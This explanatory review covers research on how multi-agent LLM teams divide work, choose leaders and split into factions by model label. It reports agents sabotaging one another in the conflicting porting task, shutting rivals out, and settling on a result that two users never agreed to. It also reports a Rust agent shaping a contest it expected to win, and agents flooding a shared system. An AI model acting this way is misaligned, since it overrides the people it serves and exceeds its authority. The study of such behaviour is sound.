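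A builder can also test the models once, before putting them to work. For *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 openly available models play six games from behavioural economics. In one, Weakest-Link, ten copies of a model each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each player receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If all ten choose 10, each earns 10, but if one chooses 0, everyone who chose 10 loses 10. In another game, O-Ring, players take resources from a shared pool to improve their own work, and taking too much leaves too little for the others. A model's average behaviour in the six games is its cooperative profile.

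The same models then worked as teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Each report got scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. Taking one standard deviation more in O-Ring was associated with scores 0.02 lower for accuracy, 0.16 lower for quality and 0.23 lower for completeness, after controlling for the model's size and benchmark scores. Higher effort in Weakest-Link was associated with slightly more accurate but less complete reports, so no single game score identifies a good team member.

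These estimates are probably less certain than they look. The 3,473 data points come from only 41 models, and each model's profile is the same in every condition. The formula that predicts the report scores has no term for other differences between models. Two very similar games about sharing a resource also have large effects on quality in opposite directions (+0.65 and −0.52), which often happens when two predictors overlap. Kumar and colleagues present the results as predictions and don't claim that a cooperative disposition causes better reports.

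About 20 rounds of all six games give a reliable profile in roughly half an hour, the time three runs of the science task take. Gemma 4 and OLMo were the most cooperative model families, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were the least. A model's family name, if accurate, is therefore some evidence of how it will behave, but a builder who can test the model itself in half an hour has little reason to rely on the name. Because the study ran each team entirely on one model, it can help a builder rule out a model for a whole team, but it doesn't show whether Gemma should plan and Qwen should review or the other way round.

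### Training models into different roles

Li and colleagues instead trained copies of one model to differ from one another. In their experiments, three copies, each starting with its own role prompt, debate a mathematics problem for two rounds and then vote. One copy has to stick to its point of view, for example, while another treats the others' opinions as additional advice.

During training, each agent earns a higher reward the closer its response is to the correct answer. A mixing network combines the estimated value of each agent's behaviour, *Q<sub>i</sub>*, into a value for the team, *Q*<sub>tot</sub>, under the condition that

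∂*Q*<sub>tot</sub> / ∂*Q<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0.

An improvement by one agent therefore can't lower the team's value. A separate part of the training teaches the agents to behave differently from one another, since three copies with the same habits would add little to what one could do alone.

Li and colleagues tried this with seven small models, six from the Llama series and one from Mistral, on seven sets of mathematics problems. The trained teams beat an ordinary debate in at least 44 of the 49 combinations of model and problem set. The average improvement ranged from 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Each set had only 100 questions, so any single comparison could easily be off by a few points.

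The role prompts contributed to this. For six of the models, the researchers trained teams without the prompts, and average accuracy fell by about 1 to 6 points. Without the part that pushes the agents to differ, it fell by about 2 to 9 points. The prompts were instructions about how to treat the other agents' answers, unlike a title such as "MathTeacher".

### What happens when a model changes

All these methods depend on information about the models, and an update can make it out of date:

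| Method | Information used | After a model changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract Net | The bidder's description of itself | Bids are accurate only if the bidder updates its description |
| Fixed job titles | The designer's judgement | The old assignment stays until the designer revises it |
| MasRouter | Written profiles and results from training | The old profiles and learned preferences stay in use |
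| Meta-Debate | A sample of work on the current question | The next audition tests the new version |
| Cooperative profile | Behaviour in six games | Someone has to run the games again |
| Learned roles | Training on questions with known answers | A new base model needs new training |

MasRouter's model profiles can become outdated without causing a crash. Each contains a model's name, a short description, its prices and its scores on four benchmarks. The Claude profile uses the name of a dated version, "claude-3-5-haiku-20241022", but the Gemini profile uses "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", the kind of name a provider can attach to a newer version. MasRouter would then keep using the old prices and scores, and the only sign of trouble might be worse answers or a higher bill. Even correcting the profile wouldn't remove what MasRouter had learned from the old version.

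Written profiles make it easy to add a new model. Yue and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 to MasRouter without extensive retraining. MasRouter chose it 12% of the time on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.4%. But DeepSeek-V3's profile listed an MMLU score of 88.5%. If that score is comparable, sending every question to DeepSeek-V3 would have been more accurate than assembling a team, although it cost more per token than the other models.

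A builder can avoid some of these problems by using dated model versions and recording the date of each test. Meta-Debate avoids nearly all of them, but it has to test the candidate models again for every question.

### Do role descriptions help?

Anthropic tested role descriptions on a larger project. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), its Frontier Red Team describes giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Every swarm ran on one of five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

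The researchers tried three prompts. In the first, they told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, they specified the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, they made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference. All three led to games that were confusing, hard to learn and ran at a speed that didn't suit people.

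The choice of model had a much larger effect on how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed code changes) became part of the main version. It also measured code sharing, based on how much other agents contributed to the files an agent worked on. An agent that works on a single file and writes 60 of the 100 lines has a code sharing score of 0.4.

Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but they often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. In the swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of its pull requests while also having a relatively large amount of shared code. Updating a model can therefore change how a team divides its work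 even if every role description stays the same.

This is fairly weak evidence against role descriptions in general. Every game was bad, so a modest improvement in organisation may not have shown in the result. The published charts average over the three prompts, so readers can't check how much merging or code sharing differed between them. The first prompt also left the agents free to specialise without being told how. Each swarm ran on a single model, so the experiment could test whether titles help similar agents organise themselves, but not whether it helps to give a role such as art to the model best suited to it.

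Other results suggest that the value of a role depends on the agents and on what the role changes. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of coordinating agents across 25,000 tasks. Agents that acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than agents under central coordination, but models below a certain level of ability did better with a rigid structure. That could explain why role prompts helped the small models that Li and colleagues trained but did little for Anthropic's much stronger ones, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that where agents with different viewpoints were placed in a debate's order significantly affected how well the debate solved reasoning problems.

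A role description is therefore most likely to help if it changes what an agent does. "Artistic direction" doesn't specify who may edit the file that contains the game's map, just as the title Leader on DivvyBench didn't specify who should reach for which ball. An instruction that one agent owns the map file and reviews every change to it would settle this. A builder can separately test whether that agent should run on Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 by keeping the instruction the same and swapping the models.

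## What happens when agents divide the work themselves?

Agents running on different models settle into different habits even if nobody assigns them roles. El Kandoussi studied this in 208 runs of the group chats about the food-delivery app, grouped into 12 series. In the baseline series, seven different working models had neutral names such as "Agent-A". Other series changed the mix of models, the names or the instructions, and a few changed the project, the language or the length of the chat.

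### How groups without roles differ

El Kandoussi defined five habits and had two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for them in all 13,786 messages:

| Habit | What a message has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Leading | Give a task to another agent by name |
| Agreeing | Name another agent and express agreement |
| Technical design | Name at least two specific technologies |
| Managing the chat | Comment on how the conversation is going |
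| Pleasantries | Say nothing of substance in under 15 words |

A label counted only if both models gave it. Their agreement averaged 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person also labelled 609 of the messages and agreed with Gemini at 0.73. This check exposed an error in a sixth label, for messages that responded to the failed DeepSeek agent. The models had included messages that simply tagged everyone in the group, and El Kandoussi filtered these out.

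How often an agent shows each habit makes up its profile. To compare two profiles *a* and *b*, El Kandoussi used their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* / (√Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*² × √Σ *b<sub>i</sub>*²).

If one agent leads in 30% of its messages and discusses technology in 40%, and another leads in 40% and discusses technology in 30%, their similarity is 0.24 / 0.25, or 0.96. If one agent only leads and the other only discusses technology, their similarity is 0. The measure doesn't depend on how often agents do things overall, so an agent that does everything half as often as another still has a similarity of 1 with it.

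These are the average similarities between agents in the main series:

| Group | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Different models, neutral names (baseline) | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Different models, no list of the other agents | 0.56 |
| Different models, no name for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Different models, no instructions at all | 0.89 |

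The gap between mixed groups and copies is El Kandoussi's strongest result, although he tried copies of only one model.

With real model names, the agents' behavior varied much less. They all talked more about technology, led less and agreed less. No model took over as leader, so the names didn't produce a ranking. El Kandoussi advises builders to use neutral names to keep the variety they get from mixing models. That advice assumes variety is useful, which he didn't test. A group that spends less time handing out tasks and more on technical detail might plan better or worse.

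Removing the list of other agents from the instructions changed nothing. Removing the agent's own name raised similarity to 0.68, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 15 runs the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Removing both, which left the instructions empty, made the different models slightly more alike than copies of one model. Either the list or the name tells an agent that it is in a group, which may be why removing one mattered much less than removing both.

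El Kandoussi also ran each model alone. Only 4.2% of messages showed any of the five habits, compared with 64.3% in groups, and he concludes that the habits come from interaction. Part of the drop follows from how the habits are defined, because a lone agent has nobody to assign tasks to or agree with by name. The drop in technical design, from 39% of messages to 4%, is better evidence, because an agent can list technologies just as easily when it is alone.

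In the baseline series, El Kandoussi found 13 genuine responses to the failed DeepSeek agent. In eight, an agent only noted the absence; in two, an agent took over some of the missing agent's work; and in three, an agent redistributed it. El Kandoussi calls this a degree of built-in fault tolerance, but the responses occurred in only 6 of the 21 runs.

Groups with real model names responded about 2.4 times per run, compared with 0.6 in the baseline, and mentioned "DeepSeek R1" by name. A recognisable name may make a failure easier to discuss. But changing the order of the agents raised the rate further, to 3.5, so order also has an effect.

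### Forty-five agents search for software flaws

Different models bring different habits to a group from the start, but copies of one model with the same instructions have to develop differences as they work. Anthropic reports that copies did this in a search for security vulnerabilities. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum, 15 open-source software projects and a virtual machine each. The agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid.

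For comparison, Anthropic sent independent agents to search parts of the code that it had picked for them. These are the results for the model Mythos Preview, with the costs in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces:

| | Agents with a forum | Agents with assigned code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

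The self-organised group found flaws at a third of the cost, possibly because it had easier places to look. The independent agents had to focus on the core directories of each project, while roughly half of the group's finds came from elsewhere. When Anthropic counted only the group's finds in the core directories, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability.

Dividing all 27 million tokens by half of the 266 finds gives about 200,000 tokens each, so the group may still have used somewhat fewer tokens per find. These are rough figures from a single comparison, though, and the total of 266 is also partly due to a longer search, as the group used four times as many tokens and was still finding vulnerabilities at a steady rate.

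The group and the independent agents found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. With Opus 4.8, the group found 41 and the independent agents found 14, with 3 in common, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's experiments. Agents that choose their own work can leave parts of the code unsearched because none of them finds those parts promising. Assigning an agent to those parts is a simple remedy, and a builder could also run both kinds of search.

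Anthropic didn't report results for a group of agents that could search anywhere but had no forum. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the agents gained from talking to one another and how much from choosing where to look.

### How copies come to specialise

During the search, the agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of vulnerability. Anthropic does not say what the specialities were or how many agents had one, so this explanation of how they arose is partly inference. The agents had the same model and prompt, so they could differ only in what they had read, found and built so far. An agent that has just written a tool for detecting one type of flaw can look for more of that type with little extra work. If it posts about this on the forum, the others have a reason to try something else. Small chance differences early in the search could therefore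 lead the agents to divide the work.

A forum alone doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. In the vulnerability search, the arbiter may have made the difference because it rejected duplicates, which gave agents a reason to look where others hadn't, but nobody has tested that explanation by removing the arbiter.

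Copies of the same model that can't communicate can make a shared resource almost useless. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all followed the same sensible plan for getting ahead of the others, which was to start programs that each sent requests 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

When agents specialise, they also know different things, and the group has to combine that knowledge. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared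 with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

In the password example, a reviewer might be the only agent that knows an old security flaw affects the reset link. If the planner and the coder already agree on a design, the reviewer may not press the point, or the others may ignore it. The decision would then be worse than if one agent had done all the work.

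### Three copies with conflicting assignments

Agents can also start work without knowing that others have been assigned to it. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to port one Python program, the first to Rust, the second to Go and the third to TypeScript, so at most one could succeed. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, observing each episode for up to four hours.

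Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into these groups:

- Force: one agent shut the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent stopped taking part.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict continued until time ran out.

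Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, and the LessWrong post ranks Sonnet 5 second. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually settled within two hours, but sometimes by force. The post also cites them as a pair in which the more capable model wasn't better at making peace.

In many truces, the agents apologised, undid the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to decide. But in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by shutting the others out before it reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic counted these as truces, so 98% is not the share of episodes that stayed peaceful.

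In several episodes, agents on Mythos 5 chose a language by testing which one produced the fastest program. The agent assigned Rust proposed such a contest after working out that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to look as if it were choosing the measures in its own favour. The other two accepted the result and gave the project to the Rust agent. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out, two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and neither had agreed to the contest.

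A rule that the lowest-numbered agent wins would have ended the conflict faster, but two users would still have suffered the same loss. Such a rule could stop the agents from overwriting one another's work, but only someone with authority over all three assignments could decide which to keep. A shared list of assignments would at least have let the agents see the conflict before they started.

Anthropic created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents extensive control over the machine they shared. The figures are weak evidence of how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use, and they cover only agents running on Claude. They do show that a builder can't rely on agents to notice an overlap and resolve it, since the older models usually failed to do so even after hours of conflict.

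### Leaders that agents choose

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents with no assigned roles organized their work during the July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It reports that the agents chose their own names, took tasks from a coordinator that emerged among them, and developed shared words for claiming or stopping work.

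Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested what happens when agents choose a leader in a formal election. They extended GovSim, the harvesting game from the Theory of Scene tests. Here the resource is fish in a lake, and each agent wants to catch as many as it can. If the lake holds *S* fish and has room for *M*, and the remaining fish multiply by ρ after each harvest, each of *k* agents can sustainably take

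ψ = (*S*ρ − *M*) / (*k*ρ).

If eight agents each take 6.25 fish (100/16) from a full lake of 100, they take 50 in total, and the other 50 double to refill the lake.

Four of the eight agents stood for election. Each candidate had a persona based on how much it valued its own catch compared with everyone else's:

- Altruistic candidates put the group first, even at their own expense.
- Prosocial candidates aimed for a good result for the group.
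- Individualistic candidates wanted the most for themselves.
- Competitive candidates also wanted the others to have less.

Some groups had one candidate of each type, while others leaned towards altruism or competition. In each of up to six rounds, each candidate wrote an agenda and the other four agents voted, with the most votes deciding the leader. All the agents saw the winning agenda, but each decided privately how much to catch. The leader then saw everyone's catch, reported on it and opened a discussion.

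These are the results for groups of eight on GPT-4o with instructions to be honest:

| Group | Total catch | Rounds survived | Runs that lasted all six rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected leader, average | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed leader, average | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

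Faulkner and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all their experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. They also caught 16.7% more and survived 35.5% longer than groups with fixed leaders.

But the average for fixed leaders includes competitive ones, whom a builder would have no good reason to appoint. On GPT-4o, groups did better with a fixed prosocial leader than with elections. But on GPT-4.1, groups of 20 that held elections among candidates who leaned towards competition caught 207 fish, compared with 173 under a fixed prosocial leader. Elections are most useful when a builder doesn't know which agent would lead well, because the group can replace a bad leader in the next round.

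The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting, either. The elected groups had four agents with leader personas, while the groups with a fixed leader had only one. Some of those extra agents caught unusually little and others unusually much, regardless of who led. A fairer test would keep the same four candidates and appoint one of them at random. Giving a leaderless group a written fishing policy would also help, since having any agenda may account for some of the benefit.

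Prosocial and altruistic candidates, who put the group first, won most of the votes, while competitive ones often got none. Voters saw the agendas in random order and judged them by their content, using them as evidence of how each candidate would lead. Losing candidates still took part in the discussion. In groups with one candidate of each type, the others referred to competitive candidates about as often as to prosocial ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

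Agents divided the catch less fairly when they elected their leaders. On a scale where 1 means all the agents caught the same amount, GPT-4o groups scored 0.79 with elected leaders and 0.97 with a fixed prosocial leader. Competitive agents took large catches while altruistic ones sometimes took almost nothing.

In half of the runs, the instructions allowed the agents to lie or leave things out in public. This did little harm to GPT-4o groups with mostly prosocial and altruistic candidates, which lasted all six rounds in all ten runs, compared with nine when they had to be honest. Groups that leaned towards competition lasted all six rounds in only one run out of ten, compared with five when they had to be honest. Prosocial candidates generally still won the most votes in these groups, so the voters hadn't simply fallen for dishonest agendas. But the competitive candidates' average catch rose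 from about 11 fish per round to 24, and the elected leader had no power to stop them.

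## What do agents do when they can see each other's model family?

Del Giudice and colleagues mixed agents from several model families and varied only what each agent could see of its own family and its peers'. The agents had no agendas, personas or private goals, whereas voters in Faulkner and colleagues' fishing elections could judge each candidate by its agenda. Groups that saw family names split into camps along those names, took longer to agree and failed more often. Del Giudice and colleagues call it factionalism when agents form clusters that match their visible labels although nothing in the task rewards it.

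### Two games about agreement

In Leader Election, each agent votes for one agent per round and may vote for itself. The group succeeds once one agent has at least 75% of the votes, which means 7 out of 9, 9 out of 12 or 19 out of 25. It fails if 20 rounds pass without a leader.

In Exclusion, each agent names another agent to remove, and the named agent leaves the game if about two-thirds of the group agree. The group wins when it shrinks to the starting size of its smallest family. A group of 12 split equally among four families therefore has to remove nine agents within 20 rounds. A group of 25 has 30 rounds to remove 20 or 22 agents, depending on whether its smallest family started with five or three.

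Neither game has a right answer, since any leader is as good as any other. After voting, each agent sends its vote and a short message to exactly two peers of its choice, and it can read only the messages sent to it.

The agents ran on five openly available models: Gemma 4 26B, GPT-OSS 20B, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and GLM-4.7 Flash. Groups of 9 used three families at a time, groups of 12 used four, and groups of 25 used all five. In half of the experiments, each family had the same number of agents. In the other half, one family had the most agents, and that family changed from run to run. For example, a group of 9 might have four agents from one family, three from another and two from a third.

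Del Giudice and colleagues compared these conditions:

- Unlabelled: agents see only numbered names.
- Labelled: agents see the true family of every agent, including their own.
- Mislabelled: the researchers shuffle the family names so that every agent has a false one, but leave the models as they are.
- Colours: a word such as "teal" or "coral" replaces each family name, either matching the real families or shuffled.

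Mislabelling agents can show whether they group by model name or by similarities in how the underlying models behave. If agents running on Qwen cluster because they write and reason alike, they should still cluster when their prompts label some of them Gemma and others Nemotron. If they cluster by name, the groups should change to match the new labels.

The researchers ran each combination of game, group size, family balance and condition 50 times. Excluding the colours, this makes 36 experiments, of which 12 had no labels and 24 had true or false family names.

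### How to measure a faction

The measurements start from how often one agent votes the way another has just voted. If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 2 in four rounds, and in three of them agent 2's next vote matches the one it received, the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a weight of 0.75.

Del Giudice and colleagues divide the average of these weights over pairs with the same label by the average over pairs with different labels. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.20, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the labels make no difference. Pairs that never made contact count as zero, so the ratio also rises when agents write mostly to peers with their own label, even if those peers are no easier to persuade than others.

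A high ratio doesn't yet prove that the group has split, so the researchers also have a program look for clusters of agents that often vote alike. The program doesn't use the labels. A score called adjusted mutual information (AMI) then compares its clusters with the labels:

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*).

*I* is how much information an agent's cluster gives about its label, *E* is the value of *I* expected by chance, and *M* is the value of *I* for a perfect match. The score is therefore 1 when clusters and labels match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

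A fairly strong split can still get an intermediate score. Suppose there are nine agents, three for each of three labels, and the clusters match the labels except that one Qwen agent and one Gemma agent have swapped. Seven of the nine agents are still grouped with their own label, but *I* is 0.97 bits, *E* is 0.49 and *M* is 1.58, which gives an AMI of about 0.44.

An experiment counted as factional only if it passed four statistical tests, two on the ratio and two on the AMI.

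### The camps follow the names

All 24 experiments with family names passed, and none of the 12 without them did. These are the average AMI scores for groups with equal families:

| Condition, and what the clusters are compared with | Election, 9 agents | 12 | 25 | Exclusion, 9 agents | 12 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels, real model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
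| True labels, real model | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| False labels, shown label | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| False labels, real model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When the names were false, the clusters matched the false names far better than the real models. The match with the real models passed the tests only in the groups of nine with unequal families, where the design forces the false names to overlap with the real families. Four of the five agents outside the largest family must be given that family's name, so all the members of one of the two smaller families always share a false name.

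When the researchers removed Gemma, or replaced it with a model called Seed-OSS, weaker camps still formed in the same pattern, so the camps also did not depend on one model. Giving all the models the same sampling settings hardly changed the result.

The groups also split by colour, so reputation isn't necessary for a split either. In Exclusion, colours divided them more sharply than family names. With shuffled labels and equal families, AMI was 0.75 to 0.95 for colours and 0.58 to 0.69 for names. In Leader Election, colours had a slightly weaker effect than names.

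The agents discussed the labels openly. When the labels showed true model names, about 60% of messages in Leader Election and 32% to 39% in Exclusion mentioned a family or its maker. No messages did in the unlabelled games. In one election, an agent running on Qwen but labelled "Gpt" wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence" and voted for another agent labelled Gpt. In an Exclusion game, an agent running on GPT-OSS but labelled Gemma in its prompt proposed starting with an agent from the GPT side.

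No model dominated in El Kandoussi's project chats with real model names, but those agents never had to vote. Here the agents only had to vote, and the label was one of the few facts they had about a candidate.

### What the labels cost

Visible names made every task slower and lowered the success rate. These are the averages without labels and with true labels, including a question-answering test based on Leader Election:

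| Task and group size | Success | Rounds | Tokens generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election, 9 agents | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 82.5% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
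| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |
| Questions, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316,000 → 346,000 |
| Questions, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report the overall effect as 30% more rounds, 55% more tokens and a drop in success from 96% to 81%. Recalculating from the separate results shows that these averages cover only the two voting games. The figures for rounds and success also leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where almost every group failed, but the token figure includes it.

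The choice of tasks affects the success rates more than the size of the drop. With the 25-agent Exclusion games added, success falls from 81% to 67%. With the question tests added instead, it falls from 91% to 78%. The increase in tokens depends more on the choice of tasks. It averages about 44% over all eight rows instead of 55%, because labels increased tokens by only about a tenth in the question tests.

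False names were no worse than true ones in the voting games. Twelve-agent groups elected a leader in 96% of games with false names and 86% with true ones, and won 57.5% of Exclusion games with false names and 50% with true ones. With 25 agents, the election results were nearly the same (85% and 84%). A builder therefore can't remove this drawback by making the labels accurate. The paper gives no figures on this drawback for colours, so it is unclear whether the sharper camps that colours produced in Exclusion also wasted more time.

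### When the leader's answer counts

The voting games have no correct outcome, so it is hard to tell whether the labels led to worse decisions or just slower ones. The question test gives some idea. In it, groups of 9 and 12 agents played Leader Election once for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions. Every agent stated its answer in each round, and the leader's answer when it was elected became the group's answer.

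The agents split again, with AMI scores between 0.28 and 0.40 under true labels and at most 0.05 without labels. Success fell by about 7 to 8 percentage points. False names lowered success slightly more than true ones here, to 72% in groups of nine and 62% in groups of twelve.

In one game with true labels, the question was how many of several stars a telescope could detect. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but backed another Qwen agent whose answer was C, writing in its reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It switched to C after the two Qwen agents it had contacted gave that answer. The group elected the Qwen candidate in round 9 with seven of the nine votes and submitted C.

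The agent used the label as evidence of ability. The label was true, but a general belief about Qwen models was much weaker evidence than checking the candidate's answer. In another published game, an agent kept its correct answer but still chose its candidate by label, and the group never elected anyone. The success rates count both outcomes as failures, so the labels may have caused more wrong answers, more deadlocks or both.

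### How the label affects a vote

To see how a label changes individual decisions, the researchers returned to the 12-agent voting games. They took the exact text an agent saw before it voted and calculated the probability its model assigned to each peer's vote. Then they subtracted the average for peers with a different label from the average for peers with the agent's own label.

The gap was very small without labels and larger with true labels, and with false labels it followed the false names. For agents on GPT-OSS in balanced elections, the gap in log-probability per token was 0.10 without labels and 0.23 (about 26% more probability per token) with true ones. With false labels, it was 0.16 when measured by the displayed names and 0.06 when measured by the real models. Agents of the same family also had slightly similar writing styles, but this similarity followed the real model regardless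 of the label, so it can't explain why the camps followed the displayed names.

However, in Exclusion with true labels, agents on GPT-OSS showed no preference for votes from their own family. The test also can't show that labels affect votes directly. An agent that has been writing to peers with its own label may have received more messages from them, and those messages are part of the text from which the model predicts its vote. Swapping only the labels in an otherwise fixed text and recalculating the probabilities would separate the labels' direct effect from the effect of the messages.

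### Why several labels make agreement harder

A group that has to agree needs one option to stand out, as heads does in Schelling's coin game. Family names can break ties when agents must split up, but when agents must agree, the names make several options stand out, because each family has its own obvious candidate.

The voting rule makes this worse. In a group of nine with three equal families, a leader needs seven votes. Two families have only six between them, so the leader needs at least one vote from every family. In a balanced group of 25 with five families, a leader needs 19 votes, which have to come from at least four families.

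The message rule probably contributes too. Each agent writes to two peers per round, and in the balanced groups of 9 and 12 it has exactly two peers with its own label, so the three can write only to each other for the whole game. If agents in a group of nine chose their two recipients at random, they would pick both peers with their own label only 1 time in 28. A public message board might weaken the camps, since everyone would see the same arguments, but the study didn't include one.

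Unlabelled agents still had numbers, and a rule such as "agent_0 leads" would have settled an election in one round. They took about seven rounds, so they weren't using the numbers very efficiently. Adding labels that several agents shared harmed the labelled groups. The paper recommends showing such labels only to the orchestrator.

Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test groups in which every agent had the same label. If those groups were also slow, part of the slowdown would come from giving the agents extra information to process rather than from dividing them.

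The prompts may also have encouraged the agents to take sides. The paper describes the games as having no stakes, but in the Leader Election prompt, the leader would speak for the others, pass on orders and be the group's only channel to humans. That gives an agent some reason to care who wins. The prompt also set no penalty for ending without a leader. But the agents in Exclusion were told that they could win or lose as a group, and they formed even stronger camps, so the missing penalty can't be the main cause.

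A larger limit is that the agents in both games only have to agree. The agents building the password-reset page would have to agree on a design, but they would also need to take different jobs. Camps might do little harm there, or even help, if the agents labelled Qwen wrote the page while those labelled Gemma wrote the email function. The study doesn't test how labels affect the quality of divided work.

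### Groups with no meaning

The psychologist Henri Tajfel found something similar in people around 1970. In his minimal group experiments, he randomly assigned participants to two groups but told them the grouping was based on something trivial, such as which paintings they preferred. They then divided rewards between other participants, knowing only which group each belonged to. Many favoured their own group, sometimes even when a more even split would have earned that group more.

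The colour experiments closely resemble Tajfel's, except that the agents in Leader Election had a common task and his participants did not. The agents' loyalty to a label made that task harder for everyone, including the agents that shared the label.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer copy of Tajfel's experiment. They gave 64 GPT-4o mini agents personas as pupils at the same school and randomly split them into two groups. Each agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 7 gave each pupil 12 points, column 4 gave one pupil 15 and the other 9, and column 1 gave them 18 and 6.

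When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose close to the middle, with averages of 6.8 to 6.9. When only one recipient was from the agent's own group, the average moved to 4.2, favouring that group. The agents were more partial when favouritism took less from the other group. The bias was statistically significant in all three versions and grew as the agents made more decisions.

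The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The bias disappeared, and the averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0. The bias came back when the researchers added doubts about whether the other group was really human to the agents' profiles or memories.

Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which it applies only when it believes a human is present. A simpler explanation may be that the agent stopped playing a pupil, and so dropped the rivalry between school groups. An agent in that role would normally assume that all the pupils are human, so telling it that the other group is human implies that its own group isn't. The experiment used one small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how current agents treat people.

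Even so, it shows that a label's meaning can matter, because colour labels are enough to cause favouritism but the label "human" stopped it. A name like "Qwen" could have either effect, depending on what a model has learned about it.

### Partners that seem to be copies

Sharing a label doesn't always make agents more generous to each other. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a game about contributing to a common pot. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and decided how many to put in. The pot grew by 60% and the players shared it equally. If a player contributes *C* and the two together contribute *T*, that player earns

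(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T* / 2.

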